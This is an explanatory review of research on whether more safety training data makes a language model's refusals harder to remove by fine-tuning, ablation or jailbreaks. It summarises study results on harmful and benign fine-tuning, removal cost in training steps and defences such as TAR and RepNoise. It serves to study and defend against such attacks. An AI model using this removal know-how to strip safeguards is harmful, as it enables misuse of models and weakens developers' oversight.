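# Does more safety training data make a language model's alignment harder to remove?

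## How safety training is added to a model, and how it comes off

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests or to answer them in a harmless way. Developers do it late in training, after the model has learned most of what it knows. They mainly use examples, called safety data, which usually pair a harmful request with a safe reply. Further training, an edit to the model's internals or a well-chosen prompt can weaken the resulting behaviour. Durability is how much of the safe behaviour remains after one such attempt of a stated size. One would expect durability to grow with the amount of safety data. Whether it does matters to anyone who pays for the data, or who releases a model and has to predict what others will do with it.

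### The order of training

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of general text, and each prediction slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. The Olmo 3 family of models is a useful example because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by two much shorter stages on selected text. These stages produce a base model, which continues a document fluently. It cannot follow instructions and has no guardrails (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025, *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*).

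The training that follows pretraining is called post-training, and it uses far less data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of its pretraining data. Post-training begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to answer a request instead of continuing it. Safety training comes next or, very often, at the same time, with safety examples mixed in with the other instruction-tuning examples.

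Developers use three main methods of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a request with a finished reply and makes that reply more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same request, one marked as better, and adjusts the weights to make the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The developers of Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, tried reinforcement learning on a small Qwen model. They sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt and discarded the prompt if the replies were all safe or all unsafe, because identical scores give the model nothing to learn from (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

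*Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's Llama 2 models, includes an example of its safety training data. The prompt asks for a brutal roast, with swearing. The reply, which a paid annotator wrote, begins "I'm sorry, but I cannot comply with that request", explains that hurting people is not acceptable, and suggests constructive feedback instead. The report also shows how safety training changes a model's answers. When asked for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars, an early version of the model wrote one that described a robbery abroad and promised repayment. The version trained with reinforcement learning for safety refused and explained why.

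Meta's annotators wrote both the requests and the replies. Each request combined a kind of risk, such as crime, hateful content or unqualified medical advice, with a way of asking, such as false premises, role play, misspelling or a language other than English. Meta collected only a few thousand written safety demonstrations before it switched to reinforcement learning, because the model's own safe replies were often more detailed than the annotators'. When Meta later compared different amounts of safety data, the full set had about 100,000 samples, alongside about 900,000 for helpfulness. More than 350 people also tried to provoke the models into unsafe answers, and Meta trained on what they found.

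Olmo 3 used a similar proportion of safety data. In the supervised stage of its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, safety collections supplied 89,642 of 2,268,468 prompts, or about 4 per cent. In the preference stage they supplied 11,881 of 200,000, or about 6 per cent. The reinforcement stage used roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category. The model's average score on safety tests still rose, from 65.8 after the supervised stage to 67.7 after the preference stage and 70.7 after the reinforcement stage. The amount of safety data therefore does not fully measure a model's safety training, because training on other data can also affect safety.

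### How it comes off

A removal attempt is anything done after safety training that weakens it, on purpose or by accident. The most studied kind is simply more training. Harmful fine-tuning uses examples that comply with harmful requests, and mathematically it is the same operation as supervised safety training. Both look for the change Δθ to the weights θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

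−Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ ; θ + Δθ)

Here uᵢ is a request, aᵢ is the reply in the training example, and p is the probability the model gives that reply. The formula is the same for refusals and harmful answers, so training makes whichever reply is in the example more likely.

Benign fine-tuning weakens safety as a side effect of training on ordinary data, such as mathematics problems or customer-service dialogues. The people who do it may never find out unless they test the resulting model on harmful requests.

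Ablation deletes a chosen component from the model's internal activity, or from the weights that produce that activity, without using training examples in the usual sense. If refusal depends on that component, the model stops refusing. Open models altered this way are called "abliterated". In *Guardrails Under Test*, a CTC Sentinel commentary on terrorist misuse of AI, Hadley (2026) reports that the abliterated models he tested had almost no guardrails.

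A jailbreak prompt is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the model still refuses such requests without the prompt. Some jailbreak prompts use ordinary persuasion or role-play. Others come from an automated search for wording that makes the model comply.

Which of these methods someone can use depends on their access to the model. Someone with only a chat window can only write prompts. A customer of a fine-tuning service can also upload examples, and the company trains a private copy of its model on them. The customer can use that copy but never sees the weights. This permits harmful and benign fine-tuning but not ablation, and the company can inspect the uploads. Stanford HAI (2024) argued in a policy brief that such services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. With an open-weight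 model, which anyone can download as a file, every removal method is available. Anyone with a copy can try as often as they like and keep the version that worked best, and the developer can neither observe the attempts nor recall the file.

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ranks these threats from easiest to hardest to defend against, starting with plain harmful requests, then manipulated inputs, then fine-tuning. Models with standard safety training handle plain harmful requests reliably, so durability is an issue only for manipulated inputs and fine-tuning.

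### Ten examples against thousands

Qi, Zeng and colleagues made the durability of safety training a research topic in October 2023 with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They studied OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could access only through the company's fine-tuning service, and the smallest chat version of Llama 2, whose weights they had. They fine-tuned each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, then tested it on 330 different harmful requests, thirty for each of eleven categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of replies with the worst grade.

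| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Training on ten examples cost less than 20 cents at OpenAI's prices and took only five weight updates for Llama 2. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the other ninety examples added almost nothing to the effect of the first ten. The models also complied broadly with test requests that were new to them, so they had not just memorised the ten answers. OpenAI's screening of uploaded data did not stop the harmful examples. A separate set of ten examples with no harmful content, written to get past such screening, raised the rate of harmful responses to as much as 87.3 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1 per cent in Llama 2.

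Training on ordinary data also made the models more harmful, though much less so. After training on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent and Llama 2's from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent. After training on Dolly, a similar collection, the rates were 23.9 and 12.1 per cent. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be helpful may directly counteract its tendency to refuse. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

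They also tested adding safety examples to the harmful fine-tuning data. With 100 safety examples alongside the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo ended at 23.0 per cent instead of 91.8. With only ten, it ended at 72.1. The 100 safety examples included during fine-tuning protected the model far better than its earlier safety training alone. This method only helps a company that controls the fine-tuning, because nobody can force someone who has downloaded a model to add safety examples to their data.

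GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are now old, but the main finding has held up on newer and larger models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of removal attempt. It scored replies from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they served a harmful request, and counted only attempts that left the model's general ability mostly intact. All 21 models could be pushed above 0.74. In a smaller trial, 64 harmful examples brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 0.93, so their size did not protect them. Each figure is the most harmful result from many tries. Each of the 21 models went through forty tries with every kind of attempt, several hundred in all, and each of the two larger ones went through thirty tries with the 64 examples. A determined owner of the weights could search in the same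 way. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a comparable result for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which answered between 72 and 79 per cent of harmful test requests after harmful fine-tuning.

Later results on ordinary data are more mixed. Hossain and colleagues again found that benign fine-tuning made models more harmful, though less so than harmful fine-tuning did, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found the same effect in models that take audio input. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini still refused more often than the open models after fine-tuning, but the answers it did give could become more toxic. However, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that the benign datasets from earlier studies did only modest damage to newer Llama and Qwen models. Benign fine-tuning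 is therefore still a risk, but results from 2023 are a poor guide to how large it is today.

*TamperBench* also compares post-trained models with their own base models after the same tampering. If safety training made a model much harder to corrupt, the post-trained model should end up less harmful. In the Qwen3 family it did, slightly. The 4-billion-parameter version had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 across malicious attempts, against 0.84 for its base model. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained models scored as more harmful than the base models, because after tampering they refused about as often and wrote better answers when they complied. The comparison is rough, since post-training includes a great deal besides safety, but it gives little sign that safety training makes a model much harder to corrupt.

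Meta's full safety set was about ten thousand times larger than the set of ten harmful examples, yet training on those ten made Llama 2 give the worst grade of answer to half the test requests. One possible explanation is that most of the safety data did little to make the model's alignment harder to remove, and a model with a fraction of that data would have lost its alignment just as easily. The other is that the number of examples is the wrong way to compare the two sets.

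The training formula gives some support to the second reading. For each token, a training example raises the model's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A refusal that the model would have produced with 99 per cent probability therefore has about a hundredth of the effect of one it would almost never have produced. Late in safety training, most refusals of a familiar kind barely change the model, while the first harmful example has nearly the maximum effect because the model gives its answer a very low probability. Ten thousand near-duplicates may then have no more effect than a few dozen distinct examples. That would explain why a raw count misleads, but it does not settle whether to measure the variety of the requests, how far into the reply the training reaches, or how early in the model's development it starts.

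## What "amount" and "hard to remove" mean

"More safety data" can mean an increase in any of five quantities. The first is the number of examples, each of which is a request paired with a reply. The second is the number of distinct requests, which is lower than the number of examples if several replies answer the same request. The third is the number of tokens, which depends on length, so a one-line refusal adds less than a page of explanation. The fourth is the number of times training runs through the same data. The fifth is the safety data's share of everything the model was trained on.

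### Counting safety data

Two invented datasets show how these counts can agree and disagree:

| | Dataset P | Dataset Q |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Distinct requests | 1,000 | 100 |
| Tokens per reply | 200 | 20 |
| Passes | 1 | 10 |
| Total reply tokens over all passes | 200,000 | 200,000 |

P and Q have the same number of examples and total tokens, but P covers ten times as many requests. A study that reported only the number of examples would make them look equal.

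Real datasets have the same problem. Much of the research on harmful fine-tuning uses BeaverTails, a collection of questions with safe and unsafe answers. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that BeaverTails repeats the same prompt with different answers, so ten thousand examples from it contain fewer than ten thousand distinct requests.

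Two datasets with the same number of examples and the same requests can have different effects. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, the researchers cut the Alpaca collection to 14,624 examples to match Dolly, then made a second version of each collection with the same requests but with answers written by a small Llama model. Training that model on its own answers left it much less harmful than training it on the original ones. This fits the training formula, since the model already assigned its own answers high probability.

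In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) deliberately separated several of these counts. They trained small models on about 10 billion tokens of general text and on 30, 150 or 300 million tokens of text about music, which is 0.3, 1.5 or 3 per cent of the general text. In some runs, a model could train on the music text repeatedly until it stopped improving. In others, it saw the text only once, so the researchers could change when the text appeared without changing the amount. Few studies of safety data separate the counts this carefully. Doubling the number of examples usually also raises the number of tokens, the number of distinct requests and the share of training, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

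Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, also proposes defining the amount by its effect, as the safety data or computation needed to bring a model's violations below a set rate, given a stated starting model, training method and test. Near-duplicates add little to an amount defined this way. But this definition measures how hard the behaviour was to train in, which may have little to do with how hard it is to remove.

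### Measuring durability

The usual score in this research is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. Researchers can turn it into a measure of durability in three ways: the ASR after a fixed removal attempt, the rise in ASR that the attempt causes, or the effort needed to push the ASR to a set level. These can rank the same two models differently, as another invented example shows:

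| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR before harmful fine-tuning | 0% | 5% | A |
| ASR after 100 harmful examples | 30% | 20% | B |
| ASR after 1,000 harmful examples | 60% | 90% | A |
| Rise after 100 examples | 30 points | 15 points | B |
| Rise after 1,000 examples | 60 points | 85 points | A |
| Examples needed to reach 50% | about 700 | about 490 | A |

The last row uses linear interpolation, which assumes that the ASR rises in a straight line between two measurements. A's ASR rises 30 points over 900 examples and needs 20 of those points to reach 50 per cent, so the estimate is 100 + 900 × 20/30 = 700. For B it is 100 + 900 × 30/70, or about 490. Real curves are seldom straight, and early examples tend to raise the ASR more than later ones. If the ASR rose with the logarithm of the number of examples, the estimates would fall to about 460 for A and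 270 for B, so A would still take more examples to reach 50 per cent. But the choice of threshold can reverse the order, since A reaches 20 per cent after about 67 examples and B after 100.

A defence called Booster looked excellent or nearly useless, depending on the strength of the removal attempt, when Hossain and colleagues tested it on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In a weak attempt, with at most 64 training steps (weight updates) and only 2 per cent harmful data, the undefended model reached a harmfulness score of 0.56 and the model with a carefully tuned Booster reached 0.07. In a full-strength attempt, every defended version they tried scored at least 0.82.

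The ASR after a fixed attempt is a suitable measure for a company that runs a fine-tuning service and can limit what customers do. For open weights, the effort needed to remove the alignment is more informative, because someone who has the weights and fails after 100 examples can keep going. Qi and colleagues compare measuring effort with rating burglar-resistant safes. One common certificate means that a safe withstands an expert with ordinary tools for fifteen minutes, and a claim about a safeguard's durability likewise needs to specify the tools and the time. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) distinguishes weak resistance from strong resistance. Longer experiments could establish weak resistance by finding the training step at which a safeguard breaks, but strong resistance would probably need a theoretical proof.

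The effort needed to remove alignment depends heavily on the method used. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on harmful answers and counted the steps until its harmfulness score passed 0.6. This took an average of 293 steps at the lowest learning rate (the learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights) and 40 steps at a rate thirty times higher. A useful estimate of effort is therefore the lowest one found after a serious search for easier methods.

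Steps can also be converted into money. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 10,000 steps on a fairly small model cost about $200. At that rate, 293 steps would cost about $6. The post adds that nobody had yet rigorously studied how the number of steps grows with model size.

A model that resists fine-tuning may not resist other attempts to remove its alignment. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* calls resistance to fine-tuning an incomplete notion of durability, because someone who runs an open model can alter its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources than retraining requires.

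### What to compare the score with

Safety measured right after training is a poor predictor of durability, partly because ASR cannot fall below zero. If one model refuses each harmful request with a probability of 99.9 per cent and another with 99.9999 per cent, both will most likely score an ASR of zero on a test of 330 requests. Yet the odds of refusing are about a thousand to one for the first model and a million to one for the second. In a simplified picture, training on each harmful example divides these odds by the same factor while the harmful answer is still improbable. If that factor is ten, the first model reaches even odds after three examples and the second after six. Feng and colleagues found this kind of gap in practice between models that scored alike after training but kept different amounts of what they had learned.

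A low score after a removal attempt can also mislead, because the model may never have been able to give a good harmful answer. Hossain and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3 base model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 0.76 after malicious tampering, against 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The two refused about equally often, 12 and 10 per cent of the time, but the small model wrote vaguer and less convincing answers, which made it look more resistant.

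For this reason, a test of durability needs the score of a model without the safety training, before and after the same removal attempt. Suppose that in the invented example this model's ASR is 70 per cent at the start and 95 per cent after 1,000 harmful examples. Model A's ASR is 70 points lower than this at the start and 35 points lower afterwards, so half the benefit of its safety training remains. Model B's benefit falls from 65 points to 5, so about 8 per cent of it remains. If the model without safety training had instead ended at 60 per cent, the same as Model A, none of A's benefit would remain.

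The ideal comparison is a copy that had the same instruction tuning without the safety examples. A raw base model is a rougher substitute. Before any tampering, the base version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.31 for harmfulness and the instruction-tuned version scored 0.64. Hossain and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the base model's poor grasp of instructions. After tampering, the instruction-tuned version reached 0.90, among the highest scores in the study. That is a rise of only 0.26, which would make the model look durable if we ignored its high starting score.

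A baseline also makes measurements of effort easier to interpret. TAR, the defence introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attempts. Rosati and colleagues counted the fine-tuning steps needed to bring a TAR model above 60 per cent on a test of hazardous biology knowledge. At the lowest of five learning rates, the TAR model had not reached that score after 510 steps, while an undefended model took 93. At the highest rate, the TAR model took 66 steps and the undefended model took 10. At the four rates where both models reached the target, the TAR model needed between three and seven times as many steps, a ratio that varied less across learning rates than either model's step count. The ratio probably overstates TAR's protection, because the undefended model started closer to the target, at 48 per cent compared with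 29 per cent for the TAR model.

### How small changes alter the result

Qi and colleagues reran the published tests of TAR and RepNoise, two defences designed to survive fine-tuning. RepNoise pushes a model's internal representation of harmful material towards random noise. Its developers had reported that Llama 2 with RepNoise still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful test questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

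Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise with the original model, data, settings and code, changing only the order of the training examples, which they reshuffled for each of five runs. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as ordinary Llama 2 after the same training. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced the method, had already reported this weakness in an appendix. With one random seed (the number that determines chance choices such as data order), the defence held for three passes over the harmful examples, but with another seed and the same learning rate, it failed within one pass.

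The results for TAR were just as unstable. The original tests included three removal attempts that had failed or only partly worked. Qi and colleagues repeated each five times, and the best run of each brought the model above 60 per cent on the biology test, close to its score before the defence. They then varied other details:

- When they replaced the original training code with a widely used library, the removal attempts succeeded more consistently against both defences.
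- A small change to the training schedule turned an unreliable attempt on TAR into a reliable one.
- An early TAR model scored about 25 per cent on the biology test, no better than guessing. It scored above 45 per cent, with no further training, when the researchers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its whole answer.

In the original RepNoise study, 75.3 per cent of the test items also appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it, so the test revealed little about how the defence handles unfamiliar requests. The TAR study averaged its main result over 28 removal attempts, which hid the fact that two of them largely broke the defence with a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. An average is reasonable for judging accidental damage by typical users, but the worst result matters more when someone is trying to remove the safeguard.

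RepNoise and TAR are special training methods, so their failure is not direct evidence about the amount of ordinary safety data. But the instability is not limited to them. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports five runs of fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on harmless data, with only the seed changed. After four passes through the data, the model could fulfil 73 or 82 per cent of harmful requests, depending on the seed. Repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model also gave different scores. A ten-point gap like the one between models A and B after 100 examples could be due to chance if each figure came from a single run.

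### Many models under the same tampering

Two benchmarks from 2026 tested many open models with the same removal attempts. Hossain and colleagues limited their TamperBench search to results that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the search favoured damaged models. One 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 59 to 18 per cent on the general test, and a model in that state complies with harmful requests but is much less able to help with them.

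With the limit in place, the undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored very similarly, with worst scores from 0.86 to 0.90 and averages over malicious attempts from 0.82 to 0.85. The search was strong enough to push all of them near the top of the scale, so these small differences are weak evidence of which model is more durable. Counting the effort needed to get each model there might still separate them. Scores also depended on the grader. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model averaged 0.85 with one automatic grader and 0.76 with another.

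Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, followed eleven models through the whole removal attempt, because a model that fails at step 50 is less durable than one that fails at step 400, even if both end with the same score. They trained each model for 500 steps on material such as biology texts and tested it every 100 steps. Safety was the share of hazardous biology questions it got wrong, and capability was its average accuracy on three general tests. They multiplied the two at each point and combined the products over the run:

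tamper resistance = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

The scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.358, with no clear relation to model size. Guessing at random on four-option questions would score about 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.19, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.194. The best of three defended Llama models beat an undefended one by 0.005, which is too small a lead to credit to the defence, since changing the number of examples per training step moved the undefended model's score by 0.022. TAR came last because it had destroyed most of the model's general ability, a loss that Hossain and colleagues also found.

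Neither benchmark isolates the effect of safety data. The models differ in size, pretraining and every later stage of training, and the developers of the Qwen and Mistral models have not published the details of their safety training. To find out whether the amount matters, researchers have to train copies of one model on different amounts of safety data and repeat the same removal attempt several times on each copy.

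## Experiments that vary the number of safety examples

At least two research groups have trained copies of one open model on different amounts of safety data and then put every copy through the same fine-tuning. In both experiments, more safety data usually left the model safer after fine-tuning on ordinary material. It helped much less against fine-tuning meant to remove the model's safety training, and in a few cases the model trained on more safety data ended up more harmful than the one trained on less.

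### Preference training on 22,500 to 65,600 examples

In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to safety-train four versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, with 22,500, 32,800, 45,000 and 65,600 examples. The examples came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of paired replies in which people marked the more helpful or less harmful one. This comparison is a side experiment in a paper mainly about how few directions in the weights carry the safety training.

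The researchers then trained each version on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o mini graded each reply from 1 to 5, and the ASR was the share of replies that got the worst grade. Before the GSM8K training, all four versions had an ASR of 0 or 1 per cent. Afterwards, according to the main text, the ASR was 33 per cent for the version trained on the fewest safety examples and 15 per cent for the version trained on the most.

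Other parts of the paper give different figures for the same comparison. An appendix puts the ASR at 53 per cent for the smallest set, 32 and 36 for the middle two, and 15 for the largest. A later table has 47 per cent for the smallest and 11 for the largest. Perin and colleagues do not explain the differences. Regrading could account for a few points, because the grader does not always give the same reply the same score, and 33 may be a misprint for 53. In every version, the largest set gave a lower ASR than the smallest, by 18 to 38 points. In the appendix, the larger of the middle two sets had the higher ASR, but a difference of four replies in a hundred could easily be chance.

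The later table also covers a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and two more kinds of fine-tuning. Every model in the table started with an ASR of zero.

| Model | Safety examples | ASR after mathematics | ASR after Alpaca | ASR after identity shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 22,500 | 47% | 69% | 69% |
| Llama 2 | 65,600 | 11% | 32% | 84% |
| Mistral | 22,500 | 12% | 80% | 48% |
| Mistral | 65,600 | 22% | 69% | 37% |

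For Llama 2, the larger safety set more than halved the ASR after ordinary training on either Alpaca or mathematics. For Mistral, it reduced the ASR by less after Alpaca. After mathematics, Mistral's ASR was higher with the larger set, though a difference of ten replies in a hundred is small when each set was tested in only one run.

Identity shifting uses the ten examples from Qi and colleagues' 2023 study that contain no harmful content but teach the model to be absolutely obedient. Here Llama 2 did worse with more safety data. The figures are averages of three runs, and Llama 2's runs with the two sets hardly overlap: 65, 65 and 78 per cent with the smaller set, and 78, 85 and 90 with the larger. The Mistral averages are much less informative, because its three runs with the larger set ended at 0, 42 and 68 per cent.

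These models differed in more than the amount of safety data. HH-RLHF covers helpfulness as well as harmlessness, and before any further training, the Llama 2 version with 65,600 examples scored 2.08 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, against 1.36 for the version with 22,500. A model that follows instructions better may also take on an obedient role more readily, which would explain the identity-shifting result, but the study does not test this.

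The larger set also meant more training. Perin and colleagues trained Llama 2 on each dataset for three passes, or about 1,540 weight updates for the largest and 530 for the smallest. Matching the largest set's number of updates would have taken nearly nine passes through the smallest. Without that comparison, the improvement after training on mathematics could come from either the additional examples or the longer safety training.

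### From no safety data to 7,700 examples

Hsiung and colleagues used smaller amounts of safety data and included a model trained with none, a baseline that Perin and colleagues lack. They trained base models on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with 0, 1,000, 5,000 or all 7,774 of their safety examples. Each example paired a different harmful request from BeaverTails with one reply from Meta's Llama 2 chat model. Safety data made up about 2, 9 and 13 per cent of the three mixtures that contained any.

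Each model then went through four kinds of fine-tuning:

- 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, from Qi and colleagues' 2023 study
- 100 harmless examples from Alpaca with answers in the form of lists, such as three tips for staying healthy
- the whole Alpaca collection, with 52,000 examples
- SAMSum, a collection of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries

The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Each score is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of replies to harmful requests that an automatic classifier marked as unsafe. Hsiung and colleagues picked the examples at random for the 1,000 and 5,000 columns. They also tried subsets chosen for similarity to the later fine-tuning data.

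| Fine-tuning | No safety examples | 1,000 | 5,000 | 7,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 22% | 7% | 3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 75% | 76% | 67% | 64% |
| 100 list examples | 79% | 77% | 73% | 70% |
| Alpaca | 55% | 56% | 41% | 32% |
| SAMSum | 56% | 49% | 37% | 30% |

Before any further fine-tuning, training on 1,000 safety examples removed about two thirds of the harmful replies, and training on the full set removed nearly all of them. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the model with 1,000 safety examples was no safer than the model with none. The model trained on the full set, which had 6,700 more safety examples, still gave unsafe replies to 64 per cent of the requests, only 12 points lower than the model with 1,000.

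After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the same increase lowered the ASR by 24 points, from 56 to 32 per cent. Compared with the no-safety baseline, the full set lowered the ASR by 60 points before fine-tuning. It still lowered it by 23 points after Alpaca and 26 after SAMSum, about two fifths of the original benefit, but by only 11 points, about a fifth, after the harmful examples. The 5,000 examples kept a quarter of their benefit after Alpaca and 15 per cent after the harmful examples, while the 1,000 examples kept none in either case. By this measure, durability did grow with the amount of data, though from a very low level.

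Measuring the rise in ASR instead would reverse the ranking for harmful fine-tuning. ASR rose by 55 points in the model trained on 1,000 safety examples and by 61 points in the model trained on the full set, because the latter started from a lower ASR.

Hsiung and colleagues also tracked how quickly fine-tuning on harmful examples weakened the model's safety. In the model with 1,000 randomly chosen safety examples, one pass through the 100 harmful examples, or five weight updates, raised the ASR from 22 to 70 per cent. They do not report the same curve for the models with 5,000 and 7,700 safety examples. Those curves would show whether more safety data slows the damage even if the final scores are close, and the speed of the damage is what matters most for open weights.

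### Four more models

The same experiment on four other models gave a much weaker result for harmful fine-tuning. Hsiung and colleagues did not train the small Qwen3 model on 1,000 safety examples.

| Model | Fine-tuning | No safety examples | 1,000 | 5,000 | 7,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 100 harmful | 82% | 84% | 78% | 73% |
| | Alpaca | 50% | 59% | 53% | 38% |
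| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 100 harmful | 85% | 86% | 82% | 86% |
| | Alpaca | 76% | 70% | 71% | 66% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 100 harmful | 86% | 53% | 86% | 90% |
| | Alpaca | 78% | 81% | 66% | 63% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 100 harmful | 72% | n/a | 72% | 74% |
| | Alpaca | 76% | n/a | 74% | 71% |

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, all five models were safer with the full set of 7,700 safety examples than with none, by 5 to 23 points. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, only the two Llama 2 models were safer with the full set. The two Gemma models and the Qwen model were slightly more harmful with it than with none, although these differences are small enough to be chance. Before fine-tuning, the full set had reduced harmfulness to 8 per cent in the larger Gemma model and 11 per cent in the Qwen model, so the safety training had worked at first, but its effect did not last after the harmful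 examples.

The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model gave the strangest result. Harmful fine-tuning left it at 53 per cent with 1,000 safety examples and at 90 per cent with 7,700. An unlucky choice of examples probably doesn't explain this, because the models trained on the two other subsets of 1,000 ended at 49 and 54 per cent. The researchers may have run that group of models differently, or a small safety set may really have suited this model better. Hsiung and colleagues do not discuss the result. They say that models tended to be safer with a larger safety set, which is true of Llama 2 but too broad for harmful fine-tuning of the other three models.

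### Adding safety data during the later training

The same study allows a direct comparison between safety data given in advance and safety data mixed into the later fine-tuning. In one defence, the researchers added safety examples equal to 10 per cent of the two small fine-tuning sets, which comes to about ten examples, and 3 per cent of the two large ones, or roughly 1,600 for Alpaca and 500 for SAMSum. These are the ASRs for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2:

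| Fine-tuning | No safety data | 7,700 examples before | Mixed in only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 75% | 64% | 49% | 44% |
| 100 list examples | 79% | 70% | 55% | 61% |
| Alpaca | 55% | 32% | 32% | 22% |
| SAMSum | 56% | 30% | 18% | 3% |

Mixing about ten safety examples into the harmful data worked better than training on 7,700 safety examples beforehand. With Alpaca, roughly 1,600 mixed-in examples matched the full earlier training, and with SAMSum, 500 beat it. Combining the two methods gave the best result in three of the four cases. The earlier training lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 18 to 3 per cent with SAMSum, but only from 49 to 44 per cent with the harmful examples.

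The timing of the safety examples may matter so much because unlikely replies have the most effect in the training formula. As the harmful examples make refusals less likely, each safety example in the mixture has more effect and pushes the probability of refusal back up. Safety data from an earlier stage cannot do this, because that stage ends before training on the harmful examples begins.

Hsiung and colleagues' other defence pairs the added safety examples with a secret phrase, which the company running the model later inserts into users' requests. After training on 100 harmful examples, the ASR was 25 per cent without earlier safety data and 27 per cent with all 7,700 earlier examples, so the earlier data did not help. After training on Alpaca, the ASR was 26 per cent without the earlier data and 4 per cent with it. This again suggests that early safety data helps when the later training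 is ordinary and includes some safety examples.

Mixing safety examples into ordinary training data goes back at least to *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), which added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 examples from Alpaca. The researchers took harmful questions from an Anthropic dataset, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe replies, and trained the first Llama models and a Falcon model on the mixture. A few hundred safety examples, about 3 per cent of the data, made the models substantially safer with little loss of ability. With too many safety examples, the models began to refuse harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds. These models had no earlier safety training, so the experiment measured how much data it takes to make a model safe, and the researchers did not then try to remove the safety training.

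Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, drew on the same safety examples and measured the effect of their number in more detail than most studies. They mixed randomly chosen safety examples with 20,000 examples from Alpaca and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the mixture, using ten random selections for each amount. They tested the models on harmful requests reworded to get past refusals.

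| Safety examples mixed in | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 350 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ASR | about 58% | 51% | 39% | 27% | 14% | 11% | 9% | 7% |

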